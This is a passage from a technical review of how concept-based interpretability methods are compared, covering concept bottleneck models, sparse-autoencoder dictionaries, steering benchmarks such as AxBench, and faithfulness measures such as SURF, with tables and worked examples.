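Researchers may use annotations both to train a model and to score the methods. The scoring annotations should always be the same for every method. Whether the training annotations should also be the same depends on the research question. If a method's main idea is a new way of labelling training images, giving every method the same labels would remove the difference the researchers wanted to test.

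### Three bottleneck models with the experts' concepts

In a 2025 preprint, published in a journal in 2026, Debole and colleagues studied what happens to a CBM's concepts when a vision-language model replaces human annotators. They used the same concept words and scoring annotations for every method but let each method keep its own source of training labels.

They tested the label-free CBM and LaBo, which both rely on CLIP, and VLG-CBM, which learns from the yes-or-no labels of the object detector Grounding DINO. For reference, they added an ordinary CBM trained on human annotations and a simple model called Naïve, trained on answers from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

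The tasks came from three datasets. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the model predicts whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, and the model predicts the person's gender from 39 other attributes, such as "goatee" and "eyeglasses". CUB has 112 attributes. Every model used the dataset's own concepts, with only small changes to the wording. Debole and colleagues left out DN-CBM because it can't be given a list of concepts in advance.

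The table shows averages over five runs. Label F1 combines precision and recall for the final prediction. Concept AUC measures how well a model's concept scores separate images with the concept from images without it. Lower leakage and higher disentanglement are better.

| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
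| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
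| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Models that predicted well often had poor concepts. On CUB, the label-free CBM predicted species almost as well as the human-label CBM, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the human-label CBM. On CelebA, the label-free CBM predicted better than the human-label CBM, but its concepts were again much worse. Many of the AUC values are below 0.5, the level expected from guessing on an ordinary AUC, so it is safer to use them to compare models within the table than to treat them as absolute levels.

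All the models used the same concept words, so the choice of words can't explain these gaps. The quality of the training labels probably explains a good part of them. Grounding DINO's labels for CUB had 97% precision and 90% recall against the experts' annotations, and VLG-CBM, which learns from those labels, had by far the best concepts of the models without human labels. On Shapes3D, the same detector had 18% precision and 64% recall, and VLG-CBM's concept AUC fell to 0.24. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-generated scenes look too different from the detector's training images.

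Leakage means that concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the true concepts contain. To measure it, Debole and colleagues sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's predicted values. If these reach F1 scores of $F_\ell^{\text{true}}$ and $F_\ell^{\text{pred}}$, then

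$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(F_\ell^{\text{pred}} - F_\ell^{\text{true}},\ 0)}{k - \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_\ell^{\text{true}}}.$$

Suppose there are three concepts, the true values give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the predicted values give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The positive gaps add up to 0.4 and the denominator is 1.5, so leakage is about 0.27. The gap is largest for the concept whose true values are least informative about the label, which suggests that the predicted values contain information beyond the concepts.

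Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts labels badly will usually have a low leakage score. LaBo's leakage of 0.01 on CUB is therefore unimpressive, because its label F1 was 0.27. The rank correlation between label F1 and leakage was 0.64 across all 75 trained models and 0.97 on CUB alone.

Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept carries information about one true concept or about many. A random forest predicts the true concepts from the learned ones, and the score depends on which learned concepts the forest uses for each prediction. The learned "goatee" concept scores 1 if it helps to predict only goatees and 0 if it helps equally with every true concept. On CelebA, "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were the most entangled concepts in the models that rely on CLIP.

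Disentanglement had a rank correlation of 0.86 with concept AUC, so for this measure the results contradict the abstract's claim that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. The results do support a weaker link between good label predictions and good concepts. The 0.86 figure should be treated with some caution, because the 75 models are five runs each of only 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the CBM with human labels was best on both measures in every dataset.

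LaBo was the only model on CUB without a network trained on birds, and Debole and colleagues blame this for its poor result. That may not be the whole explanation, because Jeon and colleagues also ran LaBo on CUB without such a network, and it reached 73.1% accuracy with their GPT-4o concept set. Their concept set may have suited LaBo better, or another difference, such as the version of CLIP, may have mattered.

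The same three methods also rank differently in the two studies, although both used CUB. With the GPT-4o set, VLG-CBM had 76.5% accuracy, the label-free CBM 73.2% and LaBo 73.1%. With the experts' attributes, the label-free CBM led VLG-CBM by 0.08 on label F1. The studies used different networks and scores, so the concept set may not be the cause, but a matched comparison on one set is not enough to establish a general ranking.

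### Running each method on both sets

When two methods come with their own concept sets, researchers can run both methods on both sets. This is a crossed design. Suppose the scores are:

| | A's concept set | B's concept set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Method B | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Method A scores higher than method B on both concept sets, by 0.07 on its own and by 0.04 on B's. If each team had reported only its own method on its own set, B would have led by 0.70 to 0.62 because its concept set is better.

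To see how much each factor contributed, let $s_{AB}$ be the score of method A on B's set, and so on. The lead can be written as

$$s_{BB} - s_{AA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AB} - s_{AA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{BA} - s_{AA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})\big].$$

The expression before the plus sign is the average gain from switching to B's set, and the expression after it is the average gain from switching to method B. Switching to B's set adds 0.12 for method A and 0.15 for method B, so the set effect is 0.135 in B's favour. Switching to method B loses 0.07 on A's set and 0.04 on B's set, so the method effect is 0.055 in A's favour. Subtracting 0.055 from 0.135 gives B's original lead of 0.08.

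Averaging over the two orders is a convention. Changing the set before the method gives a gain of 0.12 from the set and a loss of 0.04 from method B. Changing the method first gives a gain of 0.15 from the set and a loss of 0.07 from method B. The estimates differ by 0.03 because each method does relatively better on its own set, and the formula splits that 0.03 equally.

Two sets are too few to show that A is better in general. Suppose three more sets give A leads of 0.05, -0.01 and 0.06. Over all five, the average lead is 0.042, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.081. This interval assumes the five sets are a random sample of the sets a user might choose, which is optimistic. If most of the variation comes from the sets, adding more sets would narrow the interval much more than testing on more images. This is easy for methods that take any list of phrases. Several of the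 sets could even come from one source, because rerunning the same prompts can give a noticeably different list.

### Four architectures on five sets of robot parts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built datasets using a program that generates each image from a set of concepts. They therefore know the true concepts and can vary the concept set while keeping the task the same.

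In one benchmark, models classify cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". Nine body parts define a robot, and a known rule uses some of them to calculate the probability of each type. Feet come in ten shapes, five flat and five pointy, but the rule distinguishes only between flat and pointy. The training images contain six of the shapes, while the test images contain all ten.

Skirzyński and colleagues trained four kinds of model. Besides the standard CBM, they used CEM, which represents each concept by a learned vector instead of a single score, ProbCBM, which gives each concept a probability distribution, and ECBM, which learns to detect concepts and predict the label together. Each model ran on five concept sets:

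- the seven concepts of the true rule;
- 12 concepts that an annotator might list after seeing the training images, with each of the six foot shapes as a separate concept;
- the same 12 concepts, with training labels from CLIP;
- 12 concepts that a language model wrote;
- 12 single words that CLIP ranked highest.

Accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, was:

| Model | True rule | Annotator's list | Annotator's list, CLIP labels | Language model | CLIP words |
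| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 84.5 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 74.2 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 85.8 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 86.1 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

The ranking depends heavily on the concept set. ECBM came first with the concepts of the true rule and last with the annotator's list. Its lead over ProbCBM with the true rule's concepts is well within the variation between runs, but its 12-point deficit to CEM on the annotator's list is too large to be explained by that variation. CEM's accuracy varied by two points across the five sets, while ECBM's varied by 13.

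This would be easy to miss if two papers had each used only one of these lists. If one had tested ECBM with the true concepts and the other had tested CEM with the annotator's list, ECBM would have appeared to lead by 1.5 points. The formula above splits this lead into a set effect of 5.85 points in ECBM's favour and a method effect of 4.35 points in CEM's. These averages are misleading because ECBM scores 3.1 points higher than CEM on one list and 11.8 points lower on the other. When the better method changes between sets, researchers should report the whole table.

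The third and fourth columns of the table, counting from the model names, use the same 12 concepts and differ only in the source of the training labels. ECBM's accuracy rose by almost ten points when CLIP's labels replaced the true ones, while ProbCBM's fell by four. Matching the concept names is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. The CBM row is less informative here because Skirzyński and colleagues used the label-free CBM instead of the standard one on the three automated sets.

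ECBM was more accurate with CLIP's labels than with the true labels (83.8% against 74.0%), but not because the concepts were better. When a simulated user replaced all the uncertain concept predictions with the right answers, accuracy fell to 72.9% with CLIP's labels and rose to 84.3% with the true labels. Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced each model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which removed the exact scores without changing any answer. On the automated sets, this lowered accuracy about as much as using the right answers did, so the models must have relied on extra information in the scores.

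Because the rule is known, they could also measure how much a missing concept lowers accuracy. Four in ten test robots had a foot shape that was not on the annotator's list. With every concept corrected, the standard CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others. With the true rule's concepts, it classified 91% and 93% correctly. The lower accuracy on unlisted foot shapes comes from the list's incomplete coverage, so correcting the listed concepts cannot fix it.

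Their other benchmark shows why the images need to be the same too. Models check whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. They may pass difficult boards to a person, but must be right on 99% of the rest. With 50 pixels per cell, the standard CBM handled 79.8% of boards by itself and ProbCBM handled 79.5%. With the same concepts but 10 pixels per cell, they handled 58.8% and 39.6%, so the gap grew from 0.3 to 19.2 points.

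Skirzyński and colleagues present these benchmarks as tools for diagnosing models, not ranking them. Cartoon robots are much simpler than medical images, so the effects may not be the same size on medical images. But researchers can rarely change the concept set, the labels and the images one at a time in ordinary datasets, such as photographs of birds, so these causes would be hard to find there.

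### A shared concept list for language models

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compares methods that rank a language model's neurons by their relevance to a concept. It uses the same concepts for every method. Since nobody knows the correct rankings, it scores each method by how well it agrees with the others. Agreement is a weak test of correctness, because methods that make the same mistake raise each other's scores.

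*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on tasks with a more direct measure of success. In concept detection, a method must tell whether a text contains a concept. In steering, it must make a language model bring the concept into its answers, often by changing the model's activations as it writes. The tests used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, at two layers each.

For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public site that lists the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with short descriptions written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini then wrote texts for each concept, 144 for training and about 72 for testing detection. They tuned each method separately. For steering methods, this included choosing an intervention strength for each concept on half of the test instructions, which they then scored on the other half.

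Some of the methods and their average scores were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small number of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the new method of Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
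| SAE, feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs did badly even though the concept list came from their own features, which nominally gave them complete coverage. A feature may not respond to what its description says, in which case it is tested on a concept it never represented. The other methods avoid this problem because they learn each concept from texts written to fit the description.

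When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best separated the training texts, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (last two rows). That closes about 90% of the gap to the best method, so most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from the descriptions. Steering did not improve, so bad descriptions can't fully explain the deficit there. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage on the smaller Gemma model, because the available ones had been trained on the base model and not on the version Wu and colleagues tested.

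Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead took their concepts from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for SAE features whose activity on the posts predicted a tag. After dropping rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. To limit overfitting, they set the pipeline's parameters using seven forums and one layer, and kept the other four forums and another layer for testing.

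On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. However, that score was measured on Neuronpedia's concepts and at different layers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on Neuronpedia's, which suggests that the new ones are easier. In addition, Jørgensen and Hansen chose tags that SAE features already predicted well, which gives SAEs another advantage.

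Their comparison with prompting is better matched because they ran both methods on both concept lists, the Stack Exchange tags and 100 random Neuronpedia descriptions. On the Neuronpedia descriptions, the results largely agreed with AxBench. On the tags, SAEs nearly caught up with prompting at bringing in the concept but remained behind on the overall score, which also counts fluency and following the instruction. LoRA has a score on only one of the lists, and running it on the tags would show whether SAEs have caught up with it.

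### Whether a shared set favours its author

A team that writes the shared concept set may unintentionally favor its own method. The work of Jeon and colleagues is a good test case because they chose the form of GPT-4o's concepts to suit a model that locates each concept in the image.

They repeated some of their tests on CUB with the dataset's own concepts, which they had no part in choosing. One test checks location by taking the area of the image that most influenced a concept's score and asking whether it contains the point where an annotator marked the body part. The share of concepts that passed was:

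| Model | GPT-4o's concepts | CUB's own concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% | 59.8% |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 51.2% |
| Locality-aware CBM | 72.4% | 75.8% |

The locality-aware CBM's lead over the label-free CBM grew from 7 points to 16 on concepts its authors did not write, so this test gives no sign that the GPT-4o set favoured it. The increase may have other causes, because the test images and the method of deciding which concepts were present also changed.

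AxBench suggests that a concept list can even put the method it came from at a disadvantage. A win on a rival's set or an independent one is generally more convincing than a win on a method's own set. So method A's 0.04 lead over method B on B's set is stronger evidence for A than its 0.07 lead on its own set. A third-party set also helps, but it isn't necessarily neutral. CUB's attributes, for example, suit a CBM that learns from CUB's annotations.

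### When matching removes part of a method

Some methods have to be changed to use a shared concept list. LaBo normally selects its concepts from candidates that belong to particular classes. Jeon and colleagues' GPT-4o set is one list for all classes, so they ran LaBo without its selection step. Without it, LaBo reached 38.5% accuracy on the skin-disease images, while the other models reached 47.7% to 51.7%. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from the missing step, because Jeon and colleagues didn't run the original LaBo on the same images.

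Running the baseline twice, once on the shared concept set and once in full with its own concepts, would answer this objection. If the full version does much better, the result on the shared set understates what the method can do. Readers still won't know whether the selection step or the different concepts caused the improvement.

Researchers can also give every method the same few thousand candidate phrases and let each method select its own final set. This keeps selection as part of the method and still prevents one team from winning because its language model wrote better phrases. The final sets will differ in size, so researchers should report how many concepts each method kept, or limit how many each class can use, as NEC does.

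### Which algorithm, or which complete system

Whether matching is fair to LaBo depends on what the comparison is for. Someone developing a new way to detect concepts can use a matched comparison to find out which algorithm is better with the same concepts. A hospital choosing between two finished products needs to know which complete system is better, so it should test each one with the concept list its makers supply. Removing LaBo's selection step may be acceptable in a study of how models score concepts, but it would make no sense for the hospital.

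In the invented scores, method B with its own concept set is the better complete system, scoring 0.70 against 0.62 for method A with its own set, but method A is the better algorithm on both sets. A user who can replace the concept list should run method A on B's concepts. That combination scores 0.74, but neither team's paper would have reported it.

Running every method on the same concept set only works if method A can use B's list with a reasonable amount of work, and a gain of 0.04 over B may not justify annotating every concept by hand. A method that can't take a list, like DN-CBM, leaves an empty cell in the table that crosses methods with concept lists, so researchers have to compare complete systems or hold something other than the list fixed.

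## Methods that discover their own concepts

DN-CBM's sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations alone, so users can't specify a concept, such as "forked tail", for it to include. The word list that Rao and colleagues add afterwards only affects the features' names.

Factorisation methods have the same limitation. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) sets out how the methods differ. ACE, which clusters pieces of images, assigns each activation to exactly one concept. CRAFT, a factorisation method, requires both factors to be non-negative, and an SAE limits how many concepts are active at once. None of these numerical constraints refers to a human concept.

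The data don't fully determine the concepts either. If $A \approx UW^{T}$, then for any invertible matrix $R$

$$A \approx (UR)(R^{-1}W^{T}),$$

which is an equally good reconstruction with different concept directions. Requiring sparse or non-negative factors rules out many of these alternatives but often not all. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting weights give SAEs very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors. Even two runs of one method can therefore end with different concept sets.

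### Feature errors and naming errors

Suppose annotators mark a bird as having a striped belly and DN-CBM doesn't report it. DN-CBM may have no feature that responds to striped bellies, which is a feature error that only a new dictionary can fix. Or it may have such a feature but name it "zebra", which is a naming error that a better word list might fix in minutes.

Scoring each concept twice separates them. Let $F_{\text{named}}$ be the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of the feature whose name matches the concept, or zero if there is none. Let $F_{\text{best}}$ be the F1 score of whichever feature fits the annotations best, regardless of its name. Then

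$$1 - F_{\text{named}} = (1 - F_{\text{best}}) + (F_{\text{best}} - F_{\text{named}}),$$

where the first term is the feature error and the second the naming error. If the "zebra" feature scores 0.70 on striped bellies and the feature called "striped belly" scores 0.25, the total error of 0.75 splits into 0.30 for the features and 0.45 for the names. Researchers should pick the best feature on one set of images and score it on another, because otherwise luck raises $F_{\text{best}}$ and makes the naming error look larger than it is.

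The SAEs' deficit in detection on AxBench largely disappeared when Wu and colleagues ignored the features' descriptions, so in these terms most of the deficit was naming error.

Names can also change while the features stay fixed. *CFM* starts from the same naming rule as Rao and colleagues but uses a larger vocabulary and relationships between features. To find those relationships, it adds up the strength of feature $j$ over all the image patches where $j$ is active, then calculates what share of that total comes from patches where feature $i$ is also active. If $j$ has strengths of 3, 2 and 1 on three patches and $i$ is active on only the first two, the share is 5/6. If the share passes a threshold, $i$ becomes a parent of $j$, as "turtle" might be of "leatherback turtle", and the naming step uses this relationship. Scoring one dictionary under both naming rules would measure the effect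 of the names alone.

### Matching features to annotations

The tests below do not use the names. The most direct one checks whether any feature is active on the images that people labelled with a concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply this test to CUB's 312 bird attributes and to the 80 object labels of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, and compare the images where it is active with the images that have the label.

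One feature per concept is often too few, because SAEs tend to split a concept. A dictionary might have one feature for stripes and another for bellies and none for striped bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small group of features for each concept:

1. Choose the feature that best fits the labelled images.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which that feature is on.
3. Choose the feature that best fits the labelled images that remain.
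4. Keep it only if the group as a whole, counted as on when any member is on, now has a higher F1 score.

They combine at most three features by default. In an invented example, the first four of six images show the concept. Feature A is on for images 1 and 2, and feature B is on for images 3, 4 and 5. Their separate F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.57, but the F1 score is 0.89 if the concept is predicted whenever either feature is on.

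A larger dictionary scores higher by chance, just as a longer list of candidate words does. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE, and they confirmed that the untrained score rises steadily between 128 and 4,096 features. The correction is sensible but may be incomplete, because trained features follow real patterns in the images and their chance matches may therefore be better than those of random features. The formula also uses the same annotations to choose the features and to score them.

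The test distinguishes trained SAEs from random baselines, which some other measures fail to do. When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, matching scores dropped clearly, but the monosemanticity score, a common measure of whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, barely changed.

On CUB, every SAE scored well below linear classifiers trained for each concept directly on the network's activations, so the activations contained information about the birds that no small group of SAE features captured. Much of the feature error therefore comes from the SAE rather than the network it explains.

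Some of the remaining error comes from the annotations. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images with the strongest activations showed orange birds without that label, because the orange was on the underparts. The features had detected the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top images had the wrong label. A feature for something nobody annotated gets no credit, so the annotators' list serves as a concept set, though it is the same list for every method.

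### Editing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label without representing the concept. The feature that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs, aiming to change only one attribute in each. They made 2,933 usable pairs of bird images, for instance by changing a plain breast to a spotted one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes by removing one kind of object.

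For each pair, they check the group of features matched to the attribute. The group scores +1 if it switches on after the edit, -1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Averaging over pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for attributes that the edit added and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those it removed, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose adding spots switches the right group on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, while removing the plain pattern switches its group off in 50 and on in 10. The score is $0.55 - (-0.40) = 0.95$. The maximum is 2 for birds but only 1 for the scenes, where every edit is a removal, so scores from the two datasets aren't on the same scale.

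Untrained SAEs scored near zero, as they should. Among trained SAEs, larger dictionaries sometimes had lower TAPAScores. On birds with CLIP activations, the matching score of TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per image, rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, TAPAScore also fell at large sizes for three of the four types of SAE, even though their matching scores had risen. Choosing by matching score alone would have meant picking a dictionary whose features responded less reliably to the concepts.

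Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but exceptions make that hard to apply as a general rule. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, improved on the scenes as their dictionaries grew, up to 2,048 features. With activations from a different network, DINOv2, most declines were milder, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on birds at the largest sizes. The training data may also matter. These SAEs were trained on CUB or COCO, and CUB has only about 6,000 training images. On CUB, two types of SAE reconstructed test images worse as their dictionaries grew, which Klotz and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. SAEs trained on millions of images might not show this pattern.

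The edits also changed features that should have stayed the same. Groups matched to untouched attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases on the scenes and 21% on the birds. One in five is a lot for a test of selective responses, although Klotz and colleagues call this low. Imperfect edits may explain part of it, since the team rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs when they rechecked a sample that had passed their automatic filter. Attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can also share a feature, in which case editing one would affect the other.

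### Comparing the dictionary with a CBM's concepts

Rocchi and colleagues use a trained CBM as the reference instead of annotated images. Both the CBM and the SAE represent concepts as directions in the same activation space, so they ask whether the SAE's directions can rebuild the CBM's. Adding up directions with weights of zero or more gives a region they call a concept cone. For each CBM direction $v_i$ and SAE dictionary $D$, they solve

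$$\alpha_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \|v_i - \alpha^{T}D\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1,$$

where the last term favours using few features. Their main score is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \|\alpha_i^{*T}D\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}.$$

They call it coverage. It measures directions and not listed concepts, so "cone coverage" is a clearer name here.

Suppose a dictionary has two features in a plane, one pointing right and one pointing up, and we ignore the $\lambda$ term. A CBM concept pointing up and to the right lies inside the cone, so the features rebuild it completely. For a concept pointing down and to the right at 45 degrees, they can rebuild only the rightward part, which has half of the squared length. If both concepts have length 1, cone coverage is 0.75.

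Random dictionaries beat trained ones on this score in all six settings that Rocchi and colleagues tried. The table also gives $R^2$, which measures how well a linear regression on the SAE's activations predicts the CBM's concept scores.

| Network and dataset | Cone coverage, trained | Cone coverage, random | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
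| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, CUB | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions spread out more. Their dictionaries had twice as many features as the space has dimensions. By a 1962 theorem of J. G. Wendel, that many random directions have a 50% chance of forming a cone that fills the whole space, and four times as many directions as dimensions are almost certain to do so. Such a cone contains every possible concept, so containing the CBM's concepts is not evidence that a dictionary has learned them. The $\lambda$ term keeps the measured values below 1.

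This undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Rocchi and colleagues say that two types of SAE, Vanilla and Jump, align better with the CBM, partly because of their high cone coverage. On CUB, both scored between 0.58 and 0.75, about the same as random dictionaries.

Rocchi and colleagues advise reading all their measures together, since random dictionaries can be identified by high cone coverage with a low $R^2$. This works on ImageNet, but on CUB the random dictionaries have $R^2$ values of 0.71 to 0.85, not far below those of the trained ones. The number of images may be the reason. A regression with at least as many independent features as images can fit any target exactly, and the paper reports an $R^2$ of 1.0000 for a ResNet-50 dictionary with 8,192 features, more than the number of CUB training images. If the regression was fitted and scored on the same images, that value is not evidence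 that the dictionary captures bird concepts.

The measures also move in different directions as the dictionary grows. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Features per dimension | Cone coverage | $R^2$ | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.702 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

The last column shows each SAE feature's highest correlation with any CBM concept, averaged over all features. This average falls because a larger dictionary has more features for things the CBM doesn't include, which isn't necessarily a fault. Rocchi and colleagues recommend two features per dimension, saying that cone coverage levels off beyond that, but in this table nearly all of the increase comes above two features per dimension.

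The reference CBM's directions may also fail to represent the concepts they are named after, as Debole and colleagues found for several models. An SAE could then score lower for failing to reproduce the CBM's mistakes.

### Where in the image a concept is active

*CFM* trains its SAE on patches, so each feature produces a map of where it is active. This lets it compare the maps with parts and regions that people outlined in the PartImageNet and COCO-Stuff datasets. The scores measure how well a concept is localised, whether it stays on the same part across images, and how much it mixes different parts.

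Concept names don't affect the measure that keeps only the best-matching concept for each human label, but a larger dictionary again has more chances to match a label by chance. A random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the score is due to chance, as it did for Klotz and colleagues. The measure also ignores the rest of the dictionary. If 50 features match 50 labels well, the score is the same whether the other features are useful or noise.

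Spatial scores favour methods that learn from image patches over methods such as DN-CBM, which learns from one summary of the whole image. That is fair if users need to know where a concept is, but a higher spatial score doesn't show that the patch-based method found better concepts.

*CFM* also reports a consistency score that needs no human annotations. Its score on ImageNet was 0.465, compared with 0.295 for one of the earlier methods. In a separate study, people rated about 1,000 features for consistency, with five raters per feature. Raters can judge whether a set of highlighted regions has something in common without agreeing on a word for it, so human ratings also work for unnamed features.

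*AnyBottle* compares the consistency of concepts at equal budgets, which removes the advantage of having more of them. But it scores its own concepts on patches and its baselines' concepts on whole images. A patch showing a bird's wing contains little else, while a photograph of the whole bird also includes a branch and some sky. Patches that activate one concept may therefore look more alike than whole images would, even if the concepts are equally good. Scoring all methods on patches, or all on whole images, would remove this difference.

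### Faithfulness without names

The tests so far compare features with something people recognise. Faithfulness tests measure whether the concepts account for the network's output. *FACE* tests this by setting concepts to zero. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider tests of this kind unreliable. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the altered activations may be unlike any that occur in practice, which can make the network behave erratically.

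Their alternative, SURF, deletes nothing. It tries to predict the network's output from the explanation and measures the error. For class $i$, the predicted score is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\,P(h;V_i)_k,$$

where $h$ is the activation before the final layer, $P(h;V_i)_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. This is a plain weighted sum, which a person reading the explanation could in principle work out. The formula contains no names, so changing the word list has no effect on it.

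SURF measures the average error in the class scores. It also measures the error in the resulting probabilities, calculated as half the sum of their absolute differences. If the network gives crow 0.7, gull 0.2 and heron 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. This error ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

To check SURF, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose correct order they knew. One used the network's own final weights as concepts, another kept those directions but gave them random importances, and the last was entirely random. They compared SURF with the tests that came with two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. The probability errors were:

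| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Entirely random | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's test doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect errors in them. ConceptSHAP's test gave the random explanation the best score. This test trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations from the concepts, and such a network can probably recover a lot from random directions, much as a CBM's final layer can.

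SURF ranks all three correctly, although its perfect score in the first row is guaranteed by construction, because its formula has the same form as the network's final layer. SURF also doesn't measure whether an explanation is interpretable. The explanation in the first row has one direction per class, which amounts to explaining "crow" by how strongly the network scores the image as a crow. Kumar and Ahuja say researchers should pair SURF with a test of interpretability.

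They then compared seven methods with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of objects into 101 categories:

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |

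CRAFT matches the network's top class nine times in ten, but its probabilities are badly wrong, so agreement on the top class is a weak sign of faithfulness. The SAE performs best on this task by a wide margin, but on a face-attribute task MCD had a slightly lower error than the SAE (2.83 versus 3.16).

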